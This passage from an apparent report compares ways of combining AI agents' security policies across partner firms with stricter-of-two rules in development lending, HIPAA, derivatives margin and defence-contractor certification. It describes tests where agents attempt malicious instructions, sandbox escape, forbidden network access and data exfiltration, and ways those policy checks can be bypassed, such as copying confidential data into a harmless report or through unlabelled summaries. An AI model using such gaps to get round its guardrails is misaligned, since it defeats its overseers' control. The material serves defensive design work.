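Here p is the security level, T the set of permitted tools, Θ the data and memory the agent may use, B the budget, and Q a rule that makes the agent save usable work before its money runs out. The value of h is 1 if a person must approve and 0 otherwise, and E is the set of records that the system must keep. One policy is at least as strict as another if it is at least as strict on all seven items. The combination of P₁ and P₂, written P₁ ⊗ P₂, is

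(max(p₁, p₂), T₁ ∩ T₂, Θ₁ ∩ Θ₂, min(B₁, B₂), max(Q₁, Q₂), max(h₁, h₂), E₁ ∪ E₂),

where the larger p or Q is the stricter one.

The first theorem is that the combined policy is at least as strict as each of the original policies. The proof goes through the items one at a time. The tools on both lists are a subset of the tools on either list, the smaller budget is no larger than either budget, and the union of two sets of records includes every record in each. Every other item in the combined policy is also at least as strict as in either original.

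The second theorem states that the combination is the least restrictive policy that satisfies both originals. This distinguishes it from a policy that bans everything, which would also preserve every restriction. Take any other policy that is at least as strict as both originals. Its budget cannot exceed B₁ or B₂, so it cannot exceed the smaller of the two. Its tools must all be on both lists, so they must be in the intersection. Repeating this for each item shows that the other policy is at least as strict as the combination.

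Any number of partners can also combine their policies in any order and get the same result, even if they include the same policy twice.

In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) prove related results about a system that permits or blocks an agent's commands on a computer. They wrote the policy language in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs, and Lean has verified each step of theirs.

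In Tether, a rule that denies an action always overrides the rules that allow it, regardless of their order. The system collects the decisions of all the rules that apply and looks for a denial. Adding a rule cannot remove another rule's decision, so no new rule can cancel an existing denial.

One Tether policy can also *require* another, which means that both must allow an action. The bank and the insurer could write a joint policy that required each of their own policies, and it would deny any action that either one denied, whatever else it contained. Sistla and colleagues built their test policy this way, from four required policies covering secrets, system files, outgoing data and administrator rights.

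### What the proofs assume

The theorems apply only to requirements that the policy format can express. In Tripathi and colleagues' format, h records whether a person must approve, but not how many people must. If the bank requires one approver and the insurer two, both policies have h = 1, and so does the combination. The combined policy therefore loses the requirement for a second approver, unless the companies also list that person's approval among the records in E. The format also ranks security in four levels, from low to very high, but the researchers acknowledge that a real organisation might have one profile designed for safety and another for privacy, with neither ranking above the other.

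The second theorem also depends on the policy format. Requiring two reviewers for every payment above $1,000 is the least restrictive choice if a policy can contain only one threshold and one number of reviewers. A format that can set different requirements for different payments allows the looser policy worked out earlier, which still satisfies both companies.

None of these methods resolves the conflict over transcripts. Tripathi and colleagues limit how long an agent's memory may last and separately list the records to keep. If the bank limited memory to 30 days and the insurer required a year of transcripts, the combined policy could include both requirements. The theorems would still hold, because they concern the order of the policies and not whether anyone can carry them out. Tether avoids the problem because its rules impose no duties to act. They could stop an agent from deleting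 a transcript but could not make it delete one.

The software also needs correct information about each action. Tripathi and colleagues state that the chance of the system allowing an unsafe action is at most the chance that its information is wrong plus the chance that it decides wrongly when its information is right. The theorems address only the second part. If someone has labelled a medical report as public, a correct combination of two strict policies will still let the agent send it out.

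Some facts depend on what the agent did earlier. In Sistla and colleagues' example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential list of servers into it, and tries to upload it again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, although the commands are identical, because it attaches the list's confidential label to the report. In a joint system, the bank's agent might copy the list and the insurer's agent might upload the report. The insurer's software could block the upload only if the label travelled with the report.

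### What the tests measured

All three 2026 papers report tests, but none tested a system shared by two organisations.

Tripathi and colleagues compared their software with a simpler system that checked only a user's role and a list of permitted tools. They ran both on 612 sequences of agent activity containing 842 unsafe actions and 1,094 safe ones. The tests covered malicious instructions, tool misuse, document access, agents that pass work to one another, published services and overspending.

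| Result | Role and tool list | Combined policies |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions stopped | 67.1% | 94.8% |
| Safe actions stopped | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Tasks completed | 90.7% | 86.9% |
| Typical delay per check | 38 ms | 71 ms |

The combined policies stopped 798 unsafe actions, 619 of them by refusing outright. The total also includes cases where the software asked a person to approve the action or told the agent to save its work first.

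When one agent passed work to another, the simpler system let the security level fall in 31 of 188 cases, while the combined policies never did, as the first theorem predicts. The remaining failures came mostly from wrong or missing information, such as mislabelled documents and commands the software had classified incompletely. The software did worst against attempts to escape a restricted environment or reach a forbidden network, stopping 34 of 43.

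The comparison favours the combined policies because the researchers counted an action as unsafe if it broke any of their own rules, and the simpler system did not check most of those rules. The results show that the software usually applies its policy correctly, though somewhat fewer tasks are completed. They are weaker evidence of how many real attacks it would stop.

Sistla and colleagues evaluated Tether on two existing sets of tests in which coding agents did ordinary work and, in some runs, also tried to do something harmful. One set had 199 harmful and 218 ordinary runs, and the other had 145 harmful and 1,372 ordinary runs. With a single policy for all the tasks, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% of ordinary runs in the first set and 5.0% in the second. That scope leaves out some attacks in the two sets, because it excludes activity that Tether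 cannot trace, such as database queries, and attacks that break no rule about access or the movement of data.

Schneider and colleagues measured how often tools' policies are compatible. They wrote 16 policies for 32 tools and tried every combination of two and three policies. In the default mode, which requires every tool to have clearance for the most sensitive data in the session, the system blocked 79.2% of pairs and 95.5% of triples. In a looser mode, which lets tools without that clearance handle sensitive data as long as it stays inside the organisation, it blocked 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of triples.

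These rates depend heavily on which tools the researchers chose, and a company with different tools could have far fewer or far more refusals. In the looser mode, 12 of the 16 policies keep data inside the organisation, and they are all compatible with one another. Three others handle only public data and can be combined with each other but not with the first 12. The policy for sending email is incompatible with the other 15.

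### The cost of many vetoes

Each added policy can block actions that the others permit. Suppose each partner permits 90% of the useful actions an agent might take, and the partners' refusals are independent. Two partners then both permit 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of useful actions, and all *n* partners permit 0.9ⁿ.

| Partners | Useful actions permitted |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 5 | 59% |
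| 10 | 35% |

For ten partners to permit 81% between them, each would have to permit about 98%.

Long tasks make this worse. If a task takes five actions and each has an independent 81% chance of passing both partners' checks, the agent will finish only about 35% of tasks without a refusal. Two partners checking five actions makes ten checks, the same number as ten partners checking one action.

But refusals are unlikely to be fully independent. If all the partners refuse the same 10% of actions, 90% remain permitted no matter how many partners there are. If each partner refuses a different 10%, with no overlap, a group of ten permits nothing. A real group falls between these extremes, depending on how similar its members' policies are.

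Schneider and colleagues' figures show that combining policies is less restrictive when the policies are similar. In the looser mode, 57.5% of pairs are compatible. Each triple contains three pairs, so if compatibility were independent from pair to pair, only about 19% of triples would be acceptable. The actual figure is 39.5%, because any number of the 12 inward-facing policies can be combined. By analogy, a group of banks with similar rules might add another bank with few new restrictions, while one partner with unusual rules could block much of what the group does.

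Even a careful check sometimes blocks useful work by mistake. Tripathi and colleagues' software let through 95.8% of safe actions. If two companies each ran such a check and their mistakes were independent, about 92% of safe actions would pass both. With ten companies, about 65% would pass all ten checks.

A second veto also catches harmful actions that the first one missed. The same software missed about 5% of unsafe actions, so two such checks would miss only about 0.3% if their errors were independent. But most of the misses came from bad information about the action, which the partners may share. If both partners rely on the same wrong label, the second check will miss the same actions as the first.

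Schneider and colleagues accept extra refusals because staff can notice a blocked task and correct the policy, whereas nobody can undo a leak. This is a good reason to start with a strict policy, but they understate the harm of blocking an urgent action. If one partner's overly broad rules stop the shared agent from paying a claim, the customer may need the money before anyone revises the policy.

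### Who may grant an exception

Partners can allow exceptions so that some of the work the stricter policy prevents can go ahead. Suppose the insurer wants to send one customer's file to a medical specialist in Zurich, but the bank's EU-only rule blocks it. Only the bank should be able to make an exception to its own rule, as with the delegations in pull request 343.

Schneider and colleagues apply this principle inside one organisation. Their system records which rule in which tool's policy caused a refusal, so staff know whom to ask. Only the owner of that policy can relax it. In a joint system, naming the rule would also reveal part of a partner's policy, which Microsoft designs its refusal messages to avoid.

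It also matters who makes the decision within the bank. Schneider and colleagues let developers write the policies for their own tools, because they know the tools best, but expect them to prefer the most permissive policy that keeps a tool running smoothly. A central security team therefore sets the minimum requirements and audits the results. The bank team that manages the relationship with the insurer has a similar incentive, so it would be safer for that team to request the exception and for someone whose targets do not depend on the partnership to approve it. No central team oversees both companies, so each needs its own.

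Tether handles exceptions similarly. A policy can *grant* what another policy permits, but only when no rule in the main policy covers the action. A grant can never override a required policy. If the joint policy requires both companies' policies, the bank has to write the Zurich exception into its own policy.

Human approval can work as an exception agreed in advance. Tripathi and colleagues' software can return "allow", "refuse" or "ask a person", and it returned "ask a person" for 121 of the 798 unsafe actions it stopped. If one agent passes the work to another, the approval requirement goes with it. But the format does not specify whose employee must approve. If the bank and the insurer both require approval, one person at the insurer might satisfy both. To prevent this, the bank's policy would have to state that the approver must work for the bank.

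Policies can also become stricter over time without anyone intending it. Tripathi and colleagues propose changing the policy after each failed test. They list six changes, all of which tighten a restriction or add a record, and none of which addresses rules that block useful work. If two companies followed this method, each would add restrictions after incidents, and the combined policy would contain all of them. The companies would need a separate procedure for removing rules, such as a regular review of the refusals that staff had overturned.

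Frequent exceptions can weaken the shared policy. If the bank approves every transfer the insurer requests, the shared policy has moved to the insurer's standard even though the bank's written policy has not changed. The bank can detect this by counting requests and approvals for each rule. Putting an end date on each exception would also make someone decide whether to renew it.

Staff may also find ways to avoid asking. Schneider and colleagues suggest dividing a blocked chain of tools into shorter ones, each with its own combined policy. This can restore useful work safely if the second chain's input is labelled with its sensitivity. But their system treats unlabelled input as public. An employee could summarise a confidential file in one session and send out the summary in another. If nobody had labelled the summary, the second session would treat it as public.

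## "Whichever is more stringent" in lending, health privacy and derivatives

Lenders and governments used stricter-of-two clauses long before companies began to share AI agents. The World Bank Group requires the projects it finances to meet its own pollution limits or the host country's, whichever are stricter. In the US, a state health privacy law that conflicts with the federal rules still applies if it protects patients more. Banks that trade derivatives across borders can be subject to two countries' rules at once. They then have to meet the stricter of each pair of requirements, unless one regulator accepts the other's rules in place of its own.

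A lender or a public authority imposes each of these rules, so they are better evidence of how a stricter-of-two clause works once it applies than of whether two partners would choose one.

### Pollution limits on development loans

The World Bank lends to governments, and its sister institution, the International Finance Corporation (IFC), finances private companies. Both use the same guidelines on pollution and safety. The general volume, the World Bank Group's *Environmental, Health, and Safety General Guidelines* (2007), sets performance levels that a new facility can usually reach with existing technology at a reasonable cost. Where the host country's regulations differ from these levels, projects "are expected to achieve whichever is more stringent".

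For a small power plant with engines that burn oil, the Guidelines limit particles in the exhaust to 50 milligrams per cubic metre. The plant has to meet that limit even if the host country allows 75, but if the country allows only 40, the plant has to meet 40.

A project can ask for a looser level. Since 2007, the IFC and the World Bank have both written the "whichever is more stringent" clause and this exception into their own conditions. The IFC's version is in Performance Standard 3 (2012), which covers pollution. The World Bank's version, which applies to governments, is in *ESS1* (2018), the first of its environmental and social standards.

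| Version | The stricter level is | Grounds for a looser level | What the justification must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Expected | Project circumstances | The level protects human health and the environment |
| IFC | Required | Project circumstances | The level fits the objectives of Performance Standard 3 |
| World Bank | Required | The borrower's technical or financial constraints, or other project circumstances | The level fits the objectives of the Bank's standards and the Guidelines, and significant harm is unlikely |

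In the IFC and World Bank versions, the client writes the justification as part of the project's environmental assessment. Only the World Bank's version specifies who must accept it (the Bank) and lists lack of money as a reason. A borrower can therefore ask for an exception because it cannot afford the stricter level, but it must still show that the looser one is unlikely to do significant harm. Under a similar test, the delivery firm in the invented case could have cited the cost of level 3, but would have struggled to justify level 1, where its customers' expected losses were four times as high.

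Some of the Guidelines' levels have a looser alternative. The particle limit for oil-burning engines can rise from 50 to 100 if, for example, cleaner fuel is not economically feasible and the site can absorb the extra pollution. In the country that allows 75, the plant would then have to meet 75, because a lender can relax its own limit but not the country's law.

The Guidelines make an exception to the stricter-of-two rule for the quality of the surrounding air. They use the country's own standards, and use the World Health Organization's values or other international sources only if the country has none. A weak national standard can therefore displace a stricter international one. Suppose a country's annual limit for fine particles is 40 micrograms per cubic metre, compared with the WHO value of 10 that the Guidelines list. The Guidelines suggest that one project should use up no more than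 a quarter of the applicable standard, so a single plant could add 10 micrograms per cubic metre, as much as the WHO value allows from all sources together.

Someone also has to decide which of the Guidelines' levels apply to a project. IFC's website states that clients must apply the "relevant" ones. According to IFC's *EHS Guidelines Update and Consultation Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), not every level applies to every project, and the choice depends on the project's impact assessment, its circumstances and the opinion of qualified experts. The comparison with national law comes only after that choice. The parties then write the agreed levels into the project's action plan, and the lender's specialists check the client against the plan.

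Critics want less discretion. Bank Information Center's *CSO Recommendations for PS3 Climate* (2026), a submission from civil society groups, asked IFC to set "clear, enforceable expectations" when it revises Performance Standard 3 and to apply them equally to projects it funds through other financial institutions.

### What one audit found

The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO) investigates complaints about IFC projects. One of its longest cases concerns a 4,150-megawatt coal-fired power station near the port of Mundra in Gujarat, India. A subsidiary of Tata Power began developing it in 2007, with IFC as an investor. An association of fishworkers complained in June 2011, and CAO finished its audit in August 2013.

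IFC had failed to ensure that the company correctly applied the World Bank Group's 1998 guidelines for thermal power stations, which set tighter emission limits where the air is already poor. CAO found that the area around the plant should have been classed as having poor air, which would have held the company to the tighter limits. IFC had also not made sure that the plant's seawater cooling system would comply with the guidelines, although projections showed warm water spreading for kilometres into the shallow gulf.

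In both findings, the problem lay outside the wording of the stricter-of-two clause. The tighter air limits were not applied because, at an earlier step, the air had been wrongly judged clean enough for the ordinary limits. A mislabelled document could make Tripathi and colleagues' software fail in much the same way.

CAO (2025) published a monitoring report on the case in September 2025. *India*, CAO's case page, records that the case closed on 2 October, more than fourteen years after the complaint. One audit prompted by a complaint cannot show how often projects meet the Guidelines, but it is a reason to want someone other than the lender to check, because the lender usually has its own interest in the project going ahead.

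### When "stricter" means more access

HIPAA, the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, led to federal rules on how hospitals, insurers and their contractors handle patients' information. These rules normally override a "contrary" state law, but a contrary state privacy law stays in force if it is "more stringent".

The regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Preemption of State Law*, defines both terms. A state law is contrary if a hospital could not comply with both it and the federal law, or if it obstructs the federal law's purposes. If neither is true, the hospital obeys both laws, and nobody has to decide which is stricter.

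The definition of "more stringent" depends on the subject of the law:

| Subject | A state law is more stringent if it |
|---|---|
| Using or disclosing information | Restricts something that the federal rule would allow |
| Patients' access to their records, and corrections | Gives patients greater rights |
| What patients learn about how others use their data | Gives them more information |
| Patients' permission | Narrows it, protects the patient better or reduces pressure to agree |
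| Record-keeping | Requires more detail or longer retention |
| Anything else | Gives the patient more privacy protection |

Meeting one of these tests is enough. Under the first test, a state law doesn't count as stricter for stopping patients from seeing their own information, or for withholding information that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) needs to check compliance.

Suppose a hospital holds a patient's HIV test result, and consider three possible state laws.

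The first requires the hospital to get the patient's written consent before sending the result to another clinic, while the federal rule would allow it to send the result without asking. The stricter law here allows less disclosure, and the hospital can comply with both by getting consent.

The second requires the hospital to give the patient a copy sooner than the federal deadline. The hospital can again comply with both by meeting the earlier date. The stricter law here requires faster disclosure, but to the patient. HHS's *How do I know if a state law is "more stringent"* gives quicker access as an example of a more stringent law.

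The third state law forbids the hospital to give the patient the result at all, but the federal rule entitles the patient to it, so the hospital cannot comply with both. The state law is not more stringent, because the disclosure it restricts is to the patient. The federal rule therefore prevails, and the patient gets the result.

An intersection of the two policies would get the third case wrong, because it would refuse a patient's request for their own record if either policy did. That is sensible when the danger is a data leak, but it protects nobody when the person asking has a right to the data. A company that writes a stricter-of-two clause for a shared agent should state whom each control protects.

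HIPAA's definition of "more stringent" also covers the kind of dispute the bank and the insurer had over transcripts. It treats longer record-keeping as stricter, which would probably have favoured the insurer's one-year rule over the bank's deletion after thirty days. Lawmakers could have chosen the opposite, but because they chose in advance, a hospital doesn't have to argue about it when the two laws conflict.

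HHS describes a genuine conflict between the federal rule and a more stringent state law as unusual. When one occurs, nobody needs permission to follow the state law. For example, HHS (2003) explained that a state's protection for HIV information prevails automatically if it is both contrary to the federal rule and more stringent.

The drawback is that no regulator will tell a hospital in advance which law is more stringent. In guidance from an archived 2008 copy of its website, HHS declined to determine whether any state law is more stringent than the federal rule, so the hospital has to make the comparison itself. AAPC's *Preemption Analysis*, an article for medical billing and compliance staff, quotes a lawyer whose "knee-jerk" advice to privacy officers is to hire legal counsel, and reports that state courts settle disputes about stringency.

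HHS does rule on some other exceptions. It can let a contrary state law stand because the law prevents healthcare fraud, for example, or serves a compelling public health or safety need. If the public health or safety law would override part of the privacy rule, HHS has to find that the need justifies the intrusion on privacy. The request must explain in writing how the exception would affect hospitals and insurers. A state has to submit its request through its governor or someone the governor appoints. The federal rule stays in force until HHS decides. An exception ends if HHS revokes it or if either law changes so much that the reason for the exception no longer applies. Laws that require doctors to report diseases, child abuse, births or deaths stand without an application, even though they call for more disclosure.

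### Two regulators and one trade

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. For many derivatives, a clearing house stands between the two parties and pays if one of them defaults. For the rest, each party risks losing money if the other defaults. They limit that risk by handing over collateral, known as margin. *Variation margin* covers changes in the contract's value so far. *Initial margin* covers the further loss one party could suffer while replacing the contract after the other defaults.

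The Basel Committee's *Margin requirements* (2019) sets international minimum standards for margin on derivatives that do not go through a clearing house. Initial margin, for example, must cover the losses expected over ten days in 99% of cases. National regulators turn these standards into binding rules, which differ between countries. While regulators were still drafting the rules, ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, pointed out important differences between the US and European versions, as *Non-cleared margin rules pose cross-border challenge* reported.

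The Basel standard allows each country to regulate the margin that its own firms collect. If countries regulated only that, a US firm would collect margin under US rules and a European bank under European rules, so each transfer would fall under one regime. Two regimes apply to the same transfer if a country also regulates the margin its firms hand over, or if a subsidiary abroad is subject to both its parent's regulator and the local one.

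Suppose two countries' rules cover the same transfer of initial margin:

| Term | Country 1 | Country 2 | Complying with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | At least $50m | At least $40m | At least $50m |
| Acceptable collateral | Cash, government bonds or corporate bonds | Cash or government bonds | Cash or government bonds |
| Deadline | Next day | Two days | Next day |

Neither country has a stricter-of-two rule. The firms end up following the stricter term each time because nothing else satisfies both regulators.

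Sometimes a firm cannot satisfy both sets of rules. US rules require a custodian to hold certain collateral separately, but some countries' laws do not support such arrangements. Other countries' laws may not let the parties offset what they owe each other if one becomes insolvent. A&O Shearman's *US Commodity Futures Trading Commission Issues* notes that the US rule includes special provisions for trades in such places. Because of these provisions, firms do not have to choose which law to break.

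That rule comes from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates swaps, a common kind of derivative. *Release Number 7370-16* (2016) explains that covered firms generally have to follow the CFTC's margin rules for all their cross-border swaps outside clearing houses. Under *substituted compliance*, however, a firm may follow another country's rules instead if the CFTC has determined that they are comparable. According to a later notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, the foreign rules must be "comparable in outcome" but do not have to match term by term.

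According to Mondaq's *CFTC Issues Final Rules Regarding the Cross-Border Application of Its Uncleared Swaps*, a foreign firm with no guarantee from a US company can use substituted compliance with any counterparty except a US firm covered by the CFTC's margin rules or a covered firm with a US guarantee. A US group's foreign subsidiary can do the same, but it cannot use a separate exclusion that frees some other foreign firms from the margin rules altogether. A US group therefore cannot escape those rules just by trading through a subsidiary abroad. In the invented case, A could make a similar move by putting the partnership in a subsidiary with a weaker policy.

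Under the Basel standard, a firm may leave up to €50m of initial margin uncollected across a counterparty's whole corporate group. If it needs €100m from each of three companies in one group, it has to collect at least €250m in total. If each company had its own €50m allowance, the firm could collect only €150m, and groups would have a reason to create more subsidiaries.

Countries recognise one another's rules in different ways. According to ISDA's *Summary of Equivalence Determinations for Non-Cleared Margin Requirements* (2023), Australia accepted the rules of eight named jurisdictions, including the European Union, Japan and the United States, while Brazil accepted those of any jurisdiction that met the international minimum.

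### Costs, duplication and business moving away

The rules often duplicate duties. A firm can calculate initial margin with its own model only if a supervisor approves the model first. Under the Basel standard, one supervisor's approval creates no presumption that others will agree, so a firm that trades in five countries may need five approvals. The industry developed a common model, which ISDA maintains, partly because of such requirements.

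When the World Bank finances a project with other public lenders, they agree on a "common approach" with the borrower, partly so that the borrower does not have to meet several sets of requirements. This suggests that overlapping requirements are a burden in lending too, though the Bank does not quantify that burden.

The broadest assessment of the margin rules comes from the bodies that wrote the international minimum, the Basel Committee and IOSCO (the international organisation of securities regulators). Their *Review of the implementation of margin requirements for non-centrally cleared derivatives* (2025) found no evidence of material problems. Regulators who answered its survey generally thought the framework compatible with their other rules, but they were judging rules they had implemented themselves. The review also describes a thriving market in services that help firms hold collateral,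 settle disagreements and prepare contracts, and takes this as a sign that firms and governments accept the framework. It could also mean that complying is difficult enough for firms to pay for help.

Firms can object strongly when a second set of rules applies to them. In 2013 CFTC staff advised that foreign dealers would generally have to follow certain US swap rules if they used personnel in the United States to arrange trades. According to Latham & Watkins' *What to Know About the New CFTC Cross-Border Swaps Regime* (2021), CFTC staff responded to "market concerns" by granting relief from these requirements less than two weeks later, then extended the relief several times. The episode involved swap rules in general, so it provides little evidence about the cost of margin, but it shows how quickly a regulator can grant an exception when a whole industry asks for one.

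The Basel standard exists partly because the Committee fears that, without an international minimum, trading could shift to places that require less margin. Like the claim about AI partners, this is a prediction from incentives, not a measurement. The first US rules took effect in September 2016 and the EU's in January 2017, while India's requirement for initial margin began only in April 2025. Researchers could use these different dates for a rough test, comparing where large firms recorded similar trades before and after each one. A shift towards places where the rules had not yet taken effect would support the Committee's warning.

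### Who decides, and who can change the standard

The three rules divide the decisions differently:

| | Development loans | Health privacy | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is stricter | The client in its assessment, subject to the lender's review | The hospital, then a court if somebody disputes it | The firms, by working out what satisfies both regulators |
| Who can relax the rule | The lender | HHS, on request | The regulator |
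| What happens if compliance with both is impossible | The clause does not say | The more stringent state privacy law prevails, but otherwise the federal rule usually does | The US rule has special provisions for some legal systems |

Lenders follow different procedures. Under its *Environmental and Social Framework* (2016), the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) itself decides whether the host country's requirements are more stringent than its own.

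The lending clause doesn't need a rule for cases where it is impossible to meet both standards, because it mostly compares numerical limits, and a plant that meets a limit of 40 also meets a limit of 50. Privacy laws require some disclosures and prohibit others, so HIPAA needs an order of priority. A shared policy for AI agents would probably need one too, since it can require them to keep, delete or report information.

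Under the World Bank's rule, the borrower asks for an exception that would save it money, and a lender that wants the project to proceed decides whether to grant it. Under HIPAA, HHS decides. It has no loan or sale that depends on the answer, and it can grant an exception only on grounds listed in the regulation, which do not include being an important customer.

The parties to these rules cannot rewrite both of the standards being compared, so the rules don't show what would happen if they could. A power company cannot lower the World Bank Group's Guidelines to win a loan, and if its government weakened the national limits, the Guidelines' levels would still apply. A hospital cannot amend federal privacy law. Banks can lobby their regulators, but two banks cannot agree between themselves to ignore the margin rules. In the invented case, A and its rivals could lower their own policies until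 even the stricter of the two being compared was weak.

Lending comes closest to a voluntary arrangement, because a borrower that dislikes the terms can look for another lender. But another lender might set similar conditions, since IFC reports that more than 150 financial institutions use the Guidelines. A supplier of AI agents that refuses one customer's security policy may much more easily find another customer with a weaker one.

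### Accepting an equivalent standard

The margin example illustrates the case for equivalence. Firms that comply with both countries' rules have to provide $50m in cash or government bonds by the next day, although Country 1 also accepts corporate bonds and Country 2 requires only $40m, with a later deadline. This combination is stricter than either regulator thought necessary. If both sets of rules cover the likely losses equally well, following either one would give the firms the same protection at a lower cost.

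The World Bank can let a government use its own environmental laws and institutions for all or part of a project if they can achieve objectives "materially consistent" with the Bank's standards. The Bank expects this to strengthen national institutions over the long term and encourage countries to raise their standards. The same document applies the stricter-of-two rule to pollution levels and an equivalence test to a country's wider system. This division is reasonable because two limits on exhaust particles are easy to rank, but two planning systems are hard to rank if one is better at consultation and the other at inspection.

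An equivalence test could help the manufacturer and the supplier in the hardware purchase. Suppose the supplier has nobody available to approve orders above $10,000, but its software can hold each one for a day and let either company cancel it. A strict reading of the manufacturer's policy would still require a human approver. Under an equivalence test, the delay would be enough if it let the companies catch as many mistaken orders as an approver would.

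The objection is that firms will use any difference a regulator tolerates. Suppose a regulator considers $50m the right amount of margin but accepts the rules of any country that requires at least $40m. Firms that can choose where to trade will tend to choose a country that requires $40m, so the weaker standard applies in practice, with the regulator's approval. If the regulator recognises ten countries, the laxest of them will have the most influence on how much margin firms post.

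Outcomes are also harder to check than terms. Anyone can see that $40m is less than $50m, but the real test of a margin rule comes when a large firm defaults, which may not happen for years. In the meantime, a country could loosen its rules after another regulator has accepted them.

The rules contain some protection against this. Under the Basel standard, a home supervisor may accept a host country's margin rules only if it considers them consistent with the international minimum. The World Bank examines a borrower's laws, institutions and past performance before relying on them, and publishes a summary of its findings. The borrower must report significant changes to this system. If a change means the system no longer meets the Bank's test, the borrower must assess the project further and propose a remedy for the Bank's approval. The borrower normally has to apply any improvement in the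 system to the project as well.

It is hard to tell whether these protections work. The 2025 review of the margin rules found that firms exchanged much more margin than in 2012, both in total and relative to the size of their contracts. But the international minimum dates from 2013, so the comparison mostly shows the effect of introducing margin rules. Margin could have risen and still be lower than it would have been if regulators had never accepted one another's rules.

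Two companies that share an AI system would have no international minimum to fall back on. Before the manufacturer accepted the one-day delay, the companies would have to agree on what share of mistaken orders the delay must catch and who would test it. They would also need the right to return to human approval if the supplier later shortened the delay or the tests went badly.

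## Defence contractors and EU law: standards that partners cannot bargain away

For some partners, a customer or legislature has set a minimum standard that applies regardless of their own policies. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, sets security requirements for the roughly 200,000 companies that supply it. EU law imposes duties on companies that share personal data or supply parts of certain AI systems.

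The American case is more informative about enforcement. The department spent six years building a system of outside checks, then suspended the main part of it four months before it was due to start.

### Levels of security for defence suppliers

*Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the office that audits federal programmes for Congress, describes two kinds of information that suppliers must protect. *Federal contract information* is non-public information that a company receives or produces under a government contract, such as a delivery schedule. *Controlled unclassified information*, or CUI, is not secret, but a law, regulation or government-wide policy restricts who may see it. Engineering drawings of a weapon part are a typical example. Since 2016, companies have had to meet 15 security requirements to hold federal contract information and 110, taken from a NIST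 standard, to hold CUI.

The Department of War created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020. The department's October 2024 announcement, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program Final Rule Published*, says the programme was meant to check whether companies meet requirements that already applied to them. Only the top level adds new requirements. The 2024 rule cut the original five levels to three to make the programme simpler for smaller companies.

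| Level | Information | Security requirements | Who assesses the company, under the full programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The company itself, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | The company itself or, if the CUI is defence-related, an outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | Critical CUI | 134 | The department's own assessors, every three years |

At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies.

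The officials who need the product choose the level according to the information involved, and a contracting officer states it in the invitation to bid. Under the programme rule, published in the Federal Register as *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the department will not award or extend a contract if the company lacks a current passing assessment and affirmation. Under *Subpart 204.75* of the department's purchasing rules, a level 3 assessment is valid for at most three years, and only if the company's compliance has not changed since the assessment.

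### A prime contractor and a machine shop

A *flow-down clause* obliges a supplier to meet the customer's standard and to impose it on its own suppliers. Suppose a prime contractor, the company that deals directly with the department, makes guidance units and buys the metal housings from a twelve-person machine shop. The prime's purchasing agent sends drawings to the shop's quoting agent, which prices the job. Here is how the full programme would apply to them.

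The department decides that the drawings contain defence-related CUI, so the contract requires level 2 with an outside assessment. The prime has to pass that assessment before it can win the contract. The rule covers every information system that processes, stores or transmits the protected information, so it should cover both companies' agents and any logs that contain the drawings.

The shop's level depends on what the prime sends it. If the shop receives the drawings, the regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile (2024), requires it to have the same outside assessment as the prime. If it receives only federal contract information, such as quantities and delivery dates, it can assess itself at level 1, according to Ancitus' *Flow-Down to Subcontractors*, an unofficial training page. The shop needs the drawings to make the housings, so the prime can't spare it most of the cost by withholding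 them.

The prime has to verify the shop's status before it shares the drawings. A 2025 rule in the Federal Register also requires subcontractors to enter their affirmations and self-assessment results in a government database. The shop then sends the housings, along with the drawing, to a third company for heat treatment. The requirements apply to subcontractors at all tiers, so the heat-treatment company needs level 2 as well.

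The prime and the shop might both save money by letting the quoting agent run on an unprotected computer, but they cannot agree to do so. The requirement is therefore a floor, not a stricter-of-two rule, because the prime's level does not automatically pass to the shop. If the prime's contract were at level 3, the shop's minimum would still be level 2 with an outside assessment.

### Why self-declared compliance was not enough

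For several years the department relied on a contract clause and the companies' own assurances that they were complying with it. In 2019 its Inspector General reported that contractors were not consistently implementing the requirements for CUI. GAO says the department started CMMC in response.

A recent legal case suggests how long an inaccurate declaration can stand. On 3 November 2026, the Department of Justice announced that the related aerospace contractors ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace would pay $13 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, which covers false claims for government payment. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the government alleged that between January 2018 and October 2024 the companies claimed payment while knowing that they had not met the security terms of their contracts.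 The government also alleged that they lacked the required security plans for much of that time, had not fully implemented the controls, and submitted inaccurate self-assessments. For about twenty months, they allegedly kept protected information with a cloud provider without ensuring that the provider met the required standard, which is a failure to pass the requirements on to a supplier.

The settlement resolved these allegations without a court deciding whether they were true. The government did not identify any particular breach, so a company can be liable for a false declaration even if nothing has been stolen. But if the allegations are true, the declarations went uncorrected for nearly seven years.

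It is much harder to say how common this is. In *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026), the head of an IT firm estimated that about 1% of the 100,000 companies that needed a level 2 certificate had one by May 2026. The estimate covers only certification, so some of the other 99% may have met all 110 requirements and been waiting for an assessor.

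The delivery firm in the invented case has an incentive to overstate its compliance. It does better by staying at level 1 while claiming to be at level 2, and the retailer cannot easily see the difference.

An outside assessor makes that harder but also has an incentive to be lenient, since the company being assessed pays it. As a partial safeguard, the programme requires each assessment organisation to pass a level 2 assessment by the department's staff and obtain authorisation from The Cyber AB, the programme's accreditation body.

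### What certification costs

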